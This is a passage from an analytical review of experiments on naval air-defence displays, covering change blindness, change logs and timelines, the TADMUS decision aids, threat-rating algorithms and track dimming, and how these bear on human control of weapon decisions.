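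The students spent an average of 0.67 seconds looking at the aircraft whose changes they missed, against 1.67 seconds for those whose changes they caught. The short looks may have caused the misses, but they could equally be a result of them, because people keep looking at something once they have noticed a change.

A miss rate of 13% is high for a ship that has to stop every attacker. Each four-minute scenario contained eight critical changes. If the misses were independent, a participant would catch all eight in only about one scenario in three.

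Displaying an aircraft does not ensure that an operator will notice when it changes. A participant who looked at an aircraft but missed the change lacked the attention to recall its earlier state, compare that with the present one and understand the difference. A brighter symbol may draw the operator's eyes sooner, but the operator still has to make the comparison, and every extra item on the screen competes for the same attention. A remedy would have to reduce the operator's other work or use software to make the comparison, as change logs attempt to do.

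Removing tracks would reduce only part of an operator's workload. In an experiment by St. John and colleagues, people watched fifty aircraft with no other duty and missed about 13% of critical changes. The students in the frigate simulation had at most ten aircraft but three other jobs, and missed a similar share. The two tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the similar results suggest that taking away one of an operator's jobs might help as much as taking away many tracks.

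Overload may not be the whole explanation either, since people can miss a change even when they have little to watch. In a field experiment by Simons and Levin that Roberge-Vallières also describes, a stranger asked people on a university campus for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. Only half of the people giving directions noticed.

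These findings complicate the information part of the working test for human control. Even if an inquiry establishes that the display showed a track's altitude and that the officer looked at it, the officer may not have known the altitude.

Failure to look at information seems easier to correct than failure to notice it while looking. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) reports that cues based on real-time eye tracking improved mission commanders' performance in a realistic simulation of a command centre for uncrewed aircraft. These cues can direct someone to a neglected part of the display, but they can't ensure that the person takes in what it shows.

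### Thirty vessels and no decision aid

Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026), in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, measured how accurately people label contacts on a crowded screen. They gave 35 participants, 31 of them students, a map with 30 vessels in each 12-minute scenario. Every vessel had seven features, such as whether its identification transmitter was on, and a red square marked each suspicious feature. A vessel with up to two red squares counted as friendly, one with three or four as uncertain, and one with five or more as suspect. The features changed one third and two thirds of the way through each scenario. Participants had no decision aid because the researchers wanted a baseline before introducing an AI adviser.

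Mean accuracy was about 81%. In the three test scenarios, participants recognised 96% to 97% of the friendly vessels but only 71%, 60% and 75% of the suspect ones. When they called a vessel suspect, they were right at least 93% of the time. Most mistakes understated the threat by one level, with participants calling a suspect vessel uncertain or an uncertain one friendly. A captain could therefore place a good deal of trust in a "suspect" label from these participants, but an "uncertain" label would be weak evidence that a vessel was harmless.

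Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy, in which people prefer the less threatening label unless the evidence is strong. But participants may simply have counted too few red squares, either because they overlooked one or because they didn't return to a vessel that had since gained some. The researchers recorded how quickly participants caught each change but kept those results for a later phase, so it isn't yet possible to separate caution from missed updates.

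Participants recognised only 73% of suspect vessels in the training scenario, even with the rules in front of them, so forgetting the rules doesn't explain much of what they missed. The pace wasn't extreme either, since they could have spent eight seconds on each of the 30 vessels after every update. Yet they answered only 59% to 67% of true-or-false questions about events in the test scenarios correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were also somewhat overconfident in their answers.

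### What a spoken warning gains and costs

People can hear a warning wherever they are looking, so sound should help operators who miss something because they didn't look at it. Chamberland and colleagues tested this with 22 students in the frigate simulation. In each four-minute scenario, recorded voices gave 56 messages about individual aircraft. Eight were genuine warnings that an aircraft had turned hostile, and participants were supposed to ignore the other 48. They could recognise the genuine warnings by the male voice and threatening content, and these warnings were always correct.

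Participants acted on the genuine warnings far more often than on the rest, so they had understood the system. But they failed to respond to 22% of the genuine warnings within ten seconds. The failure rate falls to about 15% if they are allowed 15 seconds, but by then some of the aircraft could have turned visibly towards the ship.

The researchers then applied the ten-second limit to Vachon's data, in which a visible change of speed or course was the only cue. The median participant missed 21% of changes with the visible cue and 16% with the spoken one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With samples this small, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. The spoken warning was also needlessly hard to use, because participants had to attend to both the voice and the words while other messages kept arriving. A distinctive tone or far fewer messages might work better.

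Even with an audible warning, limited attention led participants to miss changes. They caught 85% of the changes when they had looked at the aircraft in the five seconds beforehand and 71% when they hadn't.

The irrelevant messages did some harm, even though participants knew they could ignore them. Among the non-hostile aircraft that participants mislabelled, the share they called hostile rose from 4.4% to 10.1% if a message had just mentioned the aircraft. For mislabelled uncertain aircraft, it rose from 51% to 64%. These are shares of the mistakes, not of all aircraft, so they don't show that false "hostile" labels doubled. Even so, a shift towards "hostile" labels is dangerous for an airliner.

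### Whether trained crews would do better

The students in the frigate experiments spent at most a couple of hours at the console. They applied a fixed counting rule to readings that were always correct, and no lives depended on their decisions. A naval crew has more practice and knows the local air traffic, but it also has to interpret ambiguous evidence, sometimes while tired or frightened.

Recent experiments have done little to close this gap. In *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), a study of visual and multisensory cues in a command simulation, participants learned the mission and the symbols from slides in the same three-hour session as the trials.

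The best evidence here on trained people comes from pilots. Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 studies in realistic flight simulators and found that pilots missed 32% of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway, so professional training evidently doesn't eliminate the problem. Predictions from N-SEEV, a model of attention, correlated at 0.73 with the actual miss rates in six of the conditions.

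Surprise may matter more in service than it did in the frigate experiments, where eight aircraft turned hostile every four minutes and participants knew to expect them. On many real watches, no aircraft turns hostile. Pilots missed 50% of events visible through the cockpit window when they came as a complete surprise, and 23% when they followed an earlier failure. For events on the instrument panel, they missed 41% in both cases. An air defence console is more like an instrument panel than a window, so it is uncertain how much more a crew would miss after a long quiet spell.

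## Experiments on tools that chart or log every aircraft

Overloaded operators are bad at remembering earlier readings. Software can store each aircraft's last reading, compare it with the new one and record the difference for them. These tools are the most direct test of complete displays because they help the operator without removing anything from the map.

Pacific Science & Engineering, a San Diego company working for the US Navy, developed CHEX, a log of changes. In one of the company's experiments, people using the log missed no changes. Researchers at Laval University in Quebec have tested a log modelled on CHEX alongside the timeline, known as the temporal overview display. When they gave a close copy of CHEX to students who also had to fire missiles, attackers hit the ship more often.

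### How the log and the timeline work

Suppose the frigate's fifteenth contact turns towards the ship while the officer is answering a question from the captain. CHEX adds a row to its table. When the officer selects that row, the software circles the aircraft on the map, shows its current readings and highlights the aircraft's other rows, so the officer can see that it lost height a minute earlier. Selecting the aircraft on the map highlights the same rows. The map doesn't change until the officer selects something.

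St. John and Smallman kept alerts off the map because a pop-up message covers part of it, and a red ring around every changed aircraft adds clutter without showing the officer where to start.

The timeline is meant to show which aircraft will arrive first. Tremblay, Vachon and colleagues note in *Time-Oriented Visualization and Anticipation* that operators get little explicit help with time. An aircraft 32 nautical miles away flying at 480 knots will arrive in four minutes, a minute before one that is 10 nautical miles away flying at 120 knots, although the nearer one looks more urgent on a map. The software calculates each aircraft's arrival time and places its bar accordingly, so the officer can read the order of arrival from left to right. Selecting a bar highlights the aircraft on the map. An aircraft's speed determines the size of its bar but not how fast the bar slides, which Hodgetts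 and colleagues thought new users might find hard to interpret.

### When watching was the only task

Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* reviews two experiments on CHEX. In the earlier one, undergraduates watched either 13 or 40 aircraft and tried to identify the most threatening changes, stopping for a minute at a time to do mental arithmetic. Those who had only a map and a panel of readings, comparable to the navy's equipment, correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. With 40 aircraft, students using CHEX were 80% faster than this group. A plain table with no link to the map helped less than CHEX, and adding red rings around the changed aircraft did not make the table more helpful.

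In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes then compared CHEX with instant replay. They divided 35 people among five displays and asked them to report every significant change among about 50 aircraft, such as a sudden loss of height or a departure from an air lane. Each 15-minute scenario contained 36 such changes on average. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft flew on.

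The replay button took the map back to the start of the last interruption and ran it forward at twenty times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch. People with this basic replay found about 60% of the changes, the same as people with only the map. When the software also marked the changed aircraft with red triangles during the replay, people found nearly 80%. People with CHEX found 100% and responded 57% faster than people with only the map. A fifth group had triangles that stayed on the map until the participant reported the change. This group missed few changes but made more errors than any other, because the triangles showed which aircraft had changed but not how, and people guessed.

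The experiment's conditions favored the log, though. The software listed only significant changes and made a popping sound with each new row. Participants reported a change by selecting the aircraft and the reading that had changed, both of which were named in the row. People with CHEX took an average of one second to report a change that happened in front of them, compared with 17 seconds for people with only the map. In one second they had little time to judge anything, so they were probably copying entries from the list. That is still useful, since people without the log missed so many changes. But nobody in the experiment had to decide whether an aircraft was hostile, and the team that ran it had also designed CHEX.

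The timeline also had early successes in the frigate simulation. Hodgetts and colleagues report that it led participants to plan their decisions by time and improved both their sense of timing and their overall situational awareness. A simplified version of CHEX also improved awareness, and the people who used it judged more accurately how much they knew.

### Why people prefer displays that serve them worse

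People given the basic replay used it 31 to 34 times in each 15-minute scenario, although there were only five interruptions to catch up on. They used it as often in the last scenario as in the first. While watching the replay, they missed new changes.

Smallman and St. John (2005) call this behaviour naive realism, a misplaced faith in people's ability to extract information from realistic displays. Seeing feels easy, accurate and complete, so people expect a lifelike display to be all three. In their work for the navy, users preferred miniature three-dimensional ships and aircraft to flat military symbols, but did better with the symbols in tests of naming, memory and visual search. Users also misjudged distances in three-dimensional views, especially towards the back of the scene.

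Smallman and St. John's argument weakens one of the hopes for better-organised displays, the tilted aircraft shapes in the navy prototype by Dennehy and colleagues. They cite that work as an example of designers' faith in realism, and offer a counterexample in which two realistic aircraft appear to share a heading, although one is flying level to the south-east and the other is descending to the east. The prototype's shadows may clear up some of this confusion, but the tilt alone would not.

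Naive realism also makes crews' opinions a poor guide to which display to buy. In the earlier CHEX experiment, students with the ordinary map rated their ability 26% lower after doing the task than before it. A crew that has never counted the changes it missed hasn't had its confidence corrected in this way. However, most of the evidence on tactical displays comes from Smallman and St. John's own company. The Laval experiments also show that a liking for realism can't explain everything about how people use a log.

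### The same log with missiles to fire

*Supporting dynamic change detection* reports two experiments on whether CHEX still works when operators have other tasks besides watching. In the first, 51 students did all four tasks of the frigate simulation, from classifying aircraft to shooting down the hostile ones. Of these students, 25 had the CHEX log to the right of the map and 26 had no aid.

Each four-minute scenario contained 33 changes, eight of them critical. The log listed all the changes chronologically, with a separate line for every altered reading. It made no sound and did not mark the critical ones. A student who wanted to know whether anything had turned hostile had to pick those entries out from about three times as many non-critical ones.

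Students with the log missed 14.9% of the critical changes and students without it missed 13.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published figures give a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6 percentage points fewer misses with the log to about 5 points more, so if the log reduced misses at all, the reduction was very small. The log did not make students significantly faster at noticing changes either.

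Students with the log did worse on two other measures. They were more likely to look at a change and still miss it. The researchers counted a glance at either the aircraft or its log entry as a look, so some of the extra misses may be entries that a student's eyes passed over on the way to another row. Attackers also hit the ship significantly more often when the log was on the screen, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and that result doesn't depend on the definition of a look. Accuracy in classifying aircraft did not differ significantly between the groups.

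The log did a surprising amount of harm, given that the students spent only 2.4% of their time looking at it, or about six seconds in each four-minute scenario. The researchers suggest that deciding whether to consult the log took attention even when the students decided not to, and that the occasional glance at a cluttered table hurt more than it helped. Another possible cause is that the log took space from the map, so the aircraft were closer together. The researchers consider this effect negligible because the symbols stayed the same size and never overlapped. They may be right, but a third group with an empty panel in place of the log would have shown whether the smaller map mattered.

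### The same log with nothing else to do

In the second experiment, the researchers removed the other tasks. Another 39 students watched the same kind of airspace, and the computer classified the aircraft. The students only had to select any aircraft that changed course or speed, check whether its status had become hostile, and press a button if it had. Nineteen of them had the log, which was the same unfiltered table as before.

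This time, students with the log missed far fewer critical changes (a difference of 1.6 standard deviations) and found changes faster. Their ratings of the work also moved in the opposite direction from those in the first experiment.

| Average | Four tasks, no log | Four tasks, with log | Watching only, no log | Watching only, with log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental load, out of 10 | 6.29 | 7.17 | 7.21 | 6.02 |
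| Time pressure, out of 10 | 6.43 | 6.83 | 6.20 | 5.07 |
| Share of time spent looking at the log | – | 2.4% | – | 11.5% |
| Share of aircraft selected through the log | – | 12.5% | – | 45.5% |

All the differences in load and pressure are significant except the one in time pressure among the students with four tasks.

Students without a log found watching for changes alone at least as demanding (7.21) as doing all four jobs (6.29). These ratings only partly fit the usual explanation, that a log helps when an operator has attention to spare and hurts when there is none. The comparison is loose, because the two ratings came from different students with no common standard for scoring. Still, it suggests that the log's effect depended on how much of the job it could do. The log did most of the job when students only had to find changes, but when they had to defend a ship it helped with just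 one of four parts, and reading it took their eyes off the others.

The students who only watched also varied in how much they used the log. On average they made 45.5% of their selections through it, but the spread around that average was nearly as wide as a percentage allows, so some must have made almost all their selections through the log and others hardly any. Many students chose the table of text over the map once they had time to read it, although naive realism would predict a general preference for the map. In the 15 seconds after a change that they later detected, students with the log looked at its entry for about two seconds and at the aircraft itself for about one.

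Students without the log missed far more changes in the experiment where watching was their only task than in the one where they had four tasks, the opposite of what would be expected. In a footnote, the researchers attribute this to the 15-second rule in the four-task experiment, which credited students with detecting a change if they happened to be checking the changed aircraft anyway. The miss rate of about 13% in the frigate simulation is therefore probably too low. The rule may also have hidden some of the log's benefit, because routine checks would have raised both groups' scores, but it can't account for the extra hits on the ship.

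### Returning from an interruption

CHEX's designers intended it mainly for people who look away and come back. Hodgetts and colleagues tested that use with 62 students in the frigate simulation. Of these, 21 had the timeline, 20 had a change log modelled on CHEX, and 21 had neither. In half of the four-minute scenarios, the screen went blank for 24 seconds and the student answered three yes-or-no questions about the mission, to simulate a request for information from higher command.

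After the map returned, students with no tool took 2.15 seconds to make their first click. Those with the log took 2.57 seconds and those with the timeline 2.95, and both delays were statistically significant. The delays in themselves hardly matter, since an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers about 200 metres in the 0.8 seconds that the timeline added. All three groups then worked more slowly for 20 seconds. Students without a tool returned to their earlier pace in the next 20 seconds, while those with a tool were still a little slow, though this difference was not statistically significant.

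The defence of the ship suffered more. The researchers scored each attacker by how much time it still needed to reach the ship when the student destroyed it, with zero if it got through. Students with the timeline scored significantly lower than students with no tool, and students with the log scored lower, but not significantly. The gap was similar with and without an interruption, so the tools seem to have got in the way throughout. Only students with the log reported a significantly heavier mental load. People who perform worse with a tool but don't find the work much harder have little reason to turn it off.

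Hodgetts and colleagues explain the results by attentional tunnelling, in which an overloaded person concentrates on one part of the screen and neglects the others. After an interruption, students without a tool looked first at the outer part of the map in 117 of 165 recorded cases, while students with the timeline looked first at the centre in 152 of 165. But the groups differed almost as much in where they were looking just before the screen went blank, so the interruption can't have caused the difference. Tunnelling may have been present all along, or the extra panel may have changed where on the screen it was convenient to look.

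A larger limitation of the Laval experiment is that it measured the change log's drawbacks for a returning operator but tested little of what the log is meant to do. To isolate the effect of breaking someone's concentration, the researchers made sure that no aircraft turned hostile during the interruption or for 20 seconds before or after it, so the log never had a critical change to report from the time the student was away. In the replay experiment, five or six significant changes occurred during each two-minute gap, and the log was the only quick way to find them.

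### Would practice or a better log help?

The participants were students who had first used the tools that afternoon, so inexperience may have affected the results. In an earlier study that Hodgetts and colleagues cite, people made better use of the timeline only once they had more experience. In the Hodgetts experiment, participants destroyed the average attacker when it was about 8.1 seconds from the ship in the first block of scenarios and 8.7 seconds away in the fourth. The improvement was not significant, and the groups with a tool showed no sign of catching up with those without one.

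*Supporting dynamic change detection* makes a similar point about the log. Students looked at it no more at the end of 88 minutes of practice and testing than at the beginning, and the researchers conclude that lack of training does not explain why they neglected it. That conclusion seems premature, because 88 minutes is too short to show what months at a console would do. A practised officer may classify aircraft with much less effort than a student counting threatening readings, and the second experiment shows what people can do with a log when they have that effort to spare. But a real officer must also answer radio calls and remember rules of engagement, which the students did not have to do, so it isn't obvious which of them would have more attention left over.

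The log is not hard to learn. In the replay experiment, people using it after three five-minute practice runs missed no changes.

Two findings count against a stronger objection, that the Laval version of the log was badly designed. That version mixed trivial changes with critical ones and had no sound, whereas the version in the replay experiment recorded only significant changes and announced each one. But the unfiltered log worked well for students who had nothing else to do, so clutter alone did not make it useless. And *Supporting change detection in complex dynamic situations* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2012) had already found that CHEX did not help people who were also classifying and engaging aircraft, even when it showed them less information.

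The filter that the Laval researchers recommend may still do better. But software would then decide which changes mattered, so the log would no longer be a neutral record, and an important change that the software ranked too low would appear further down the table, among the trivial ones. The researchers acknowledge that such a system would make errors and that operators might rely on it too much or stop trusting it.

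Students could not close or shrink the log in the four-task experiment. Hodgetts and colleagues suggest removing the tools just after an interruption, when the workload is highest, and bringing them back gradually. St. John and Smallman, by contrast, think new information is most likely to be worth the clutter at that moment. In a separate study of people supervising a mission, they had found that displaying new messages directly on the map worked better than waiting for the user to ask for them. Following the advice from Hodgetts and colleagues would defeat the log's main purpose, because a log that disappears when the officer turns back to the map can't show what happened during the interruption. Letting the officer decide when to open it would avoid this problem but add a decision at a busy moment.

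The Laval group also suggests moving the alerts onto the map, so that the officer doesn't have to look over at a side panel. The red triangles in the replay experiment were on the map, and people who saw them knew where to look but often not what had happened. An alert on the map would probably need a word or two of description, which would bring back the clutter that CHEX was designed to avoid. In *Pip and pop*, Chamberland, Hodgetts and colleagues instead used an audible alarm to help people notice visual changes while doing several tasks.

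A log of every change helped people whose only job was to watch, which suggests a simpler remedy that none of the experiments tested. One crew member could read the log and call out the changes that matter, while the officer who decides whether to fire keeps an uncluttered map. The officer would depend on that crew member's choice of what to mention, but could ask them questions. A warship's combat information center has enough people to give someone this job, but sparing anyone would be harder in a Patriot battery, which has two operators in a shelter.

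## Trials of displays that rank, dim or explain threats

Students using the unfiltered log in *Supporting dynamic change detection* had to decide which changes mattered. Software can also do some of this judging by ranking the tracks, dimming some of them or explaining why one looks hostile. US Navy laboratories and their contractors began testing such displays in the 1990s, mostly on people who had done the job at sea.

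### A programme that began with two opposite mistakes

The navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after two disasters in the Persian Gulf. In 1987 the captain of the frigate USS Stark judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat, and its missiles killed many of the crew. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner. A display that only made officers quicker to shoot might have saved the Stark, but it would have made mistakes like the Vincennes's more likely, so the programme needed displays that helped officers tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones.

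Researchers first measured how well officers did with their existing displays, in a baseline experiment described in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). Twelve serving naval personnel worked in six pairs, one as captain and the other as tactical action officer, while other navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes each, set in crowded airspace near a coast. Each scenario contained background traffic and 11 to 14 contacts that needed attention.

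The researchers counted an average of 14 errors that could cause deaths or serious political embarrassment, with a range of nine to 22. The pairs carried out only about half of the actions that the rules of engagement required.

Many errors were failures of memory. Officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered an aircraft as descending when it was climbing, or forgot whether they had already warned a pilot. Some mistakenly dismissed an aircraft because it had passed its closest point to the ship, although it could still launch a missile from there. Officers also tended to keep their first assessment of a track regardless of what they learned later.

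Most of the errors recorded in the baseline were experienced officers losing their place in a procedure. Firing at the wrong aircraft was rare. Of the errors that the researchers attributed to lost awareness, 29% were incorrect warnings, such as warning an aircraft that was still inside its own country's airspace, and 3% (two cases) were incorrect engagements. In those two cases, the researchers faulted officers for skipping a step, either identifying the aircraft or warning it, and the aircraft may have been a proper target.

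### Fitting the display to the way officers think

Earlier decision aids mostly calculated and compared options. Officers seldom work that way, according to an analysis, reported by Hutchins and colleagues, of 14 real incidents involving cruisers with Aegis, the navy's main air defence system. Officers compared several options in only 5% of their decisions about what to do. Of the 183 decisions in the incidents, 103 were judgements about what was going on. Analysts concluded that officers made about 87% of those judgements by recognising a situation as similar to one they had met before (feature matching), and the rest by building an explanation that fits conflicting or incomplete facts (story generation).

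The prototype therefore concentrated on helping officers work out what a track was. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a set of panels that supplemented the ordinary map. One panel plotted the selected track's height against its distance from the ship, along with its past path and the reach of both sides' weapons. An officer could see a dive on the plot without remembering the aircraft's earlier height. Another panel showed each planned response, such as a warning, as a bar running from the earliest useful moment to the latest. A ranked list showed the ten tracks that the software rated most pressing.

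The designers decided not to have the prototype filter the data. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that officers who reviewed early versions had said they wanted the raw readings before deciding to engage. The paper distinguishes a status display, which shows the situation, from a command display, which tells the user what to do without giving reasons. An officer given only a command has to work backwards from it to a justification. The prototype's panels were mainly status displays, though the response bars also prompted the officer to act.

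A display fitted to the way officers already think makes familiar patterns easier to recognise, but if they cling to their first impression, it may also lead them to see an attack that isn't happening. To counter this, the designers built a panel called Basis for Assessment to support story generation.

For the selected track, this panel showed the software's assessment (threat, non-threat or unknown), the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions needed to accept it. If the officer on the frigate selected the fifteenth contact and the software classified it as a threat, the supporting evidence would include the missing IFF reply, the speed and the descent. The evidence against might be that the contact is lined up with a coastal airport. One assumption would be that the contact is carrying a weapon, and Morrison and colleagues suggest that a commander could check this by sending a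 friendly aircraft to look. The officer could also call up the opposite assessment and see which facts they would have to explain away to accept it.

### What eight expert teams did with the prototype

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, each built around a captain and a tactical action officer. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team played two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added, in varying order, for a total of 32 runs.

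The researchers asked each team at set moments which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams with the prototype named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. The difference had disappeared by the late check, possibly because the threats had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

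They also spent less of their time reading sensor data to one another. Hutchins and colleagues describe a captain who heard the tactical action officer order a warning, glanced at the track's history and saw why. This is a small gain for human control, because the captain saw the evidence and not just a label.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears. The drop in spoken sensor data was barely significant, with a test statistic of 2.16 against a threshold of about 2.13. The calculation used 16 paired observations from only eight teams, and observations from the same team tend to be similar. The researchers also conclude that the prototype lowered workload and raised confidence, but they present no measurements of either.

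More seriously, the trial measured how teams handled threats but provided very little evidence about how they handled harmless aircraft. Morrison and colleagues do not report how often teams fired, or prepared to fire, at them, but they counted warnings and uses of fire-control radar against approaching tracks and found no difference. Several of their experts objected that this count proved little, since a commander who understood the situation might sensibly avoid provoking a pilot. The objection seems fair, but it also weakens the baseline finding that officers took only half of the required actions, because some of the omissions may have been good judgement.

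Officers rated Basis for Assessment highly as a way to avoid attacking friendly or neutral aircraft. They looked more often at the quick graphic panels in the upper half of the screen, and said the evidence panel helped most when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. These opinions are the trial's only evidence on preventing mistaken attacks like the one that brought down the airliner, and Smallman and St. John's work on naive realism gives some reason to be wary of opinions about displays. The trial also could not separate the panels' effects, so it is not known how much of the improvement came from explaining the threats and how much from plotting their height.

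### How officers rate an aircraft

Experienced users told the designers that the algorithm behind the panel was too simple. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises the studies that followed, with navy personnel who had served an average of three and a half years at sea in air defence. The studies identified 18 cues that such personnel use to judge aircraft, typically six to 13 for any one track. The six most important were, in order, where the aircraft came from, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a civil air route, and what kind of radar it was using.

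Speed, course and distance were not among the top six factors, although they are obvious inputs to a software threat value. A score that relies on them could differ from an experienced officer's ranking even when both use the same radar picture.

Participants began with a guess about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and checked the cues against what they expected of that type. When a reading didn't fit, they kept their original guess, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the reading. They might still raise the threat rating, especially if the odd reading concerned one of the top six cues. The same habit also appeared in the baseline experiment, and it gives the first label a crew assigns to a track more influence than the later evidence may justify.

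Liebhaber and Feher then describe an algorithm that imitates the process. It starts with a typical rating for that kind of aircraft, on a scale from 1 to 7, and adjusts it cue by cue. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The algorithm checks the six main cues first, and checks others only if one of the six is unexpected. Its ratings correlated at 0.708 with those of 17 experienced people. The reported significance level implies that this correlation was calculated from about ten data points. If so, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.93.

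Even a perfect correlation would show only that the algorithm's output matched officers' judgments. If officers underrate a certain kind of attack, software that copies their weights will underrate it too. An officer who sees the software reach the same answer may then mistake it for independent confirmation, although it largely repeats officers' own judgment.

The redesigned panel does better on another problem, scores given without reasons. It rates each threat as high, medium or low, because officers felt that a number implied more precision than the judgement deserved. Below the rating it lists every cue in order of importance, with a bar showing how much each one raised or lowered the rating. An officer could see that a "high" rests mostly on a missing IFF reply, which a broken transponder would also explain. Liebhaber and Feher offered the panel as a proposal that still needed a usability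 study, so the case for it rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

St. John and colleagues compared a display on which an algorithm used threat scores to fade the less threatening aircraft with one where nothing faded. Unlike an explanation, fading requires almost no reading. In a realistic simulation of naval air defence, 27 experienced US Navy users monitored a cluttered airspace and carried out defensive responses against significant threats.

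Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25%. The benefit was greatest for threats far from the centre of attention, and 25 of the 27 users preferred the dimmed display. Users distrusted the algorithm's assessments and spot-checked them, which the researchers considered appropriate. Dimming had "very little effect" on which aircraft users judged to be significant threats. St. John and colleagues had reported no effect on those judgements in a conference paper on the experiment a year earlier.

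A threatening aircraft at the edge of the map stands out more when the aircraft around it are faded. If the gain is largest at the edges and judgements barely change, most of the time saved was probably spent searching. For example, a 25% improvement on a 40-second response would save ten seconds, during which an aircraft at 480 knots covers 1.3 nautical miles.

*Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* found that fifteen air force pilots searched faster and more accurately when the display dimmed, shrank or removed the symbols cluttering it, or turned them into dots, than when it left them unchanged. Finding a symbol is a narrower task than deciding whether to shoot at it. Still, if fading a track gives most of the speed that removing it would, there is little reason to remove it, because operators can't spot-check a track that isn't displayed.

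### Why the spot checks matter

Users who spot-check the faint aircraft keep dimming from having the same effect as filtering. Spot-checking may also explain why dimming changed so few judgements, since users could form their own view of the aircraft they checked.

A less reassuring possible explanation is that the algorithm agreed with the users about most aircraft, so fading had few chances to mislead anyone. To test the display, a trial needs tracks that the software gets wrong but an officer would get right by looking properly, such as the slow propeller aircraft loaded with explosives. These tracks are a small share of the total, so an average over all aircraft would hardly change if users missed a couple of them.

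The effect of a worse algorithm would depend on whether its errors were common or rare. Users would soon notice common errors and check more often, losing some of the time that dimming had saved. They might eventually switch dimming off, which would be annoying but fairly safe.

Rare errors are more dangerous because checks seldom find them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one faded track in 200 is a real threat and that an officer checks 20 faded tracks on each watch. The chance of finding no threat among them is 0.995^20, or about 90%. Over ten watches it is still 37%. An officer could check correctly for weeks, find nothing and reasonably conclude that the checks were a waste of time. A better algorithm makes that conclusion more likely, and if officers stop checking, nobody catches the remaining errors.

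A simulator trial is unlikely to detect this, because it must include threats to measure anything and it ends long before users have had months of uneventful use. The 27 users also had professional reasons to be wary of unfamiliar software. Their rate of spot-checking may therefore be close to the highest a navy could expect. Training could help maintain the habit by hiding simulated threats among the faded tracks, so that users sometimes find one when they check.

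### Displays that adapt to the operator

In the navy experiment, the display faded tracks according to the threat they posed. More recent designs also account for how busy the operator is or where they are looking.

In *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis done with Saab Surveillance, the Swedish defence company's radar business, Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested an adaptive filter for radar operators. When the workload was high, people performed better, had better situational awareness and felt more in control with the filter. When it was low, the filter made little difference to performance or awareness, and people felt more in control without it.

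This suggests using a filter that comes on only when the screen gets busy, which is sensible, but a busy operator also has the least time to check what the filter has done. Hallenberg and Palmgren carried out the AI's part by hand instead of building a working one, so their test shows what a filter can do when it works properly, but not how people would cope with a real one's mistakes. Operators could also feel just as much in control if the filter had removed a missile from the screen, so feeling in control does not show that they have control.

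In the simulated drone mission of *Eyes on the Mission*, participants' performance improved, although 88% said they had not noticed the eye-tracking cues. The researchers consider this an advantage of the design because very prominent cues have annoyed people in other studies.

In a weapon system, a cue that users don't notice seems more like a drawback. Users in the dimming experiment could see that the software had faded an aircraft, so they could distrust it and check. People who don't know that software is directing their eyes have no reason to look elsewhere. The cues in the drone study may well have pointed to the right places, but if they had been wrong, most participants would not have known there was anything to correct. Noticeable cues may be a little annoying, but that seems acceptable if it lets officers recognize and ignore them.

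### Small trials and fast responses

The number of people in these trials was small, and the measures of success varied a good deal.

| Trial | Participants | What counted as doing well |
|---|---|---|
| Hutchins and colleagues, baseline | 12 naval personnel in six teams | Following the rules of engagement and keeping track of contacts |
| Morrison and colleagues, prototype | Eight expert teams | Naming the contacts that experts named; timely defence |
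| Liebhaber and Feher, algorithm | 17 experienced naval personnel | Agreement between the algorithm and the people |
| St. John and colleagues, dimming | 27 experienced naval users | Timely responses to threats, with judgements unchanged |
| *Visual Search and Decluttering* | 15 air force pilots | Quick and accurate search |

Samples of this size can reveal a large change in speed, particularly when each person tries both displays, but they provide little evidence about rare disasters. If none of eight teams had fired at an airliner, the true rate could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If none of 27 people had made that mistake, the rate could still be as high as about 10%. A navy would need hundreds of runs, with harmless aircraft that look hostile, to learn whether a display makes crews less likely to shoot down an airliner, as the Vincennes did.

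The 25% improvement is encouraging for the time part of the working test for human control. An officer can respond faster by finding the track sooner or by thinking about it less, and only finding it sooner helps with control. The gains at the edge of the screen and the stable judgements both suggest that users found tracks sooner. The trial provides less evidence about the ability to refuse, because users were looking for threats to respond to and did not have to accept or reject a machine's proposal to fire.

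The people who run the ship determine whether officers can use the saved time for judgement. With ten extra seconds, an officer could call the aircraft again on the distress frequency or ask the identification supervisor whether it is following an air route. But a navy that reads about the time saving in a test report could instead decide that one officer can now watch a third more tracks.

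## Experiments on how far people follow a machine's advice

When the frigate's software recommends firing two missiles at the fifteenth contact, the officer has to judge that recommendation as well as the display. The officer may approve a bad recommendation out of automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of checking the evidence. The officer may also reject a good recommendation, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

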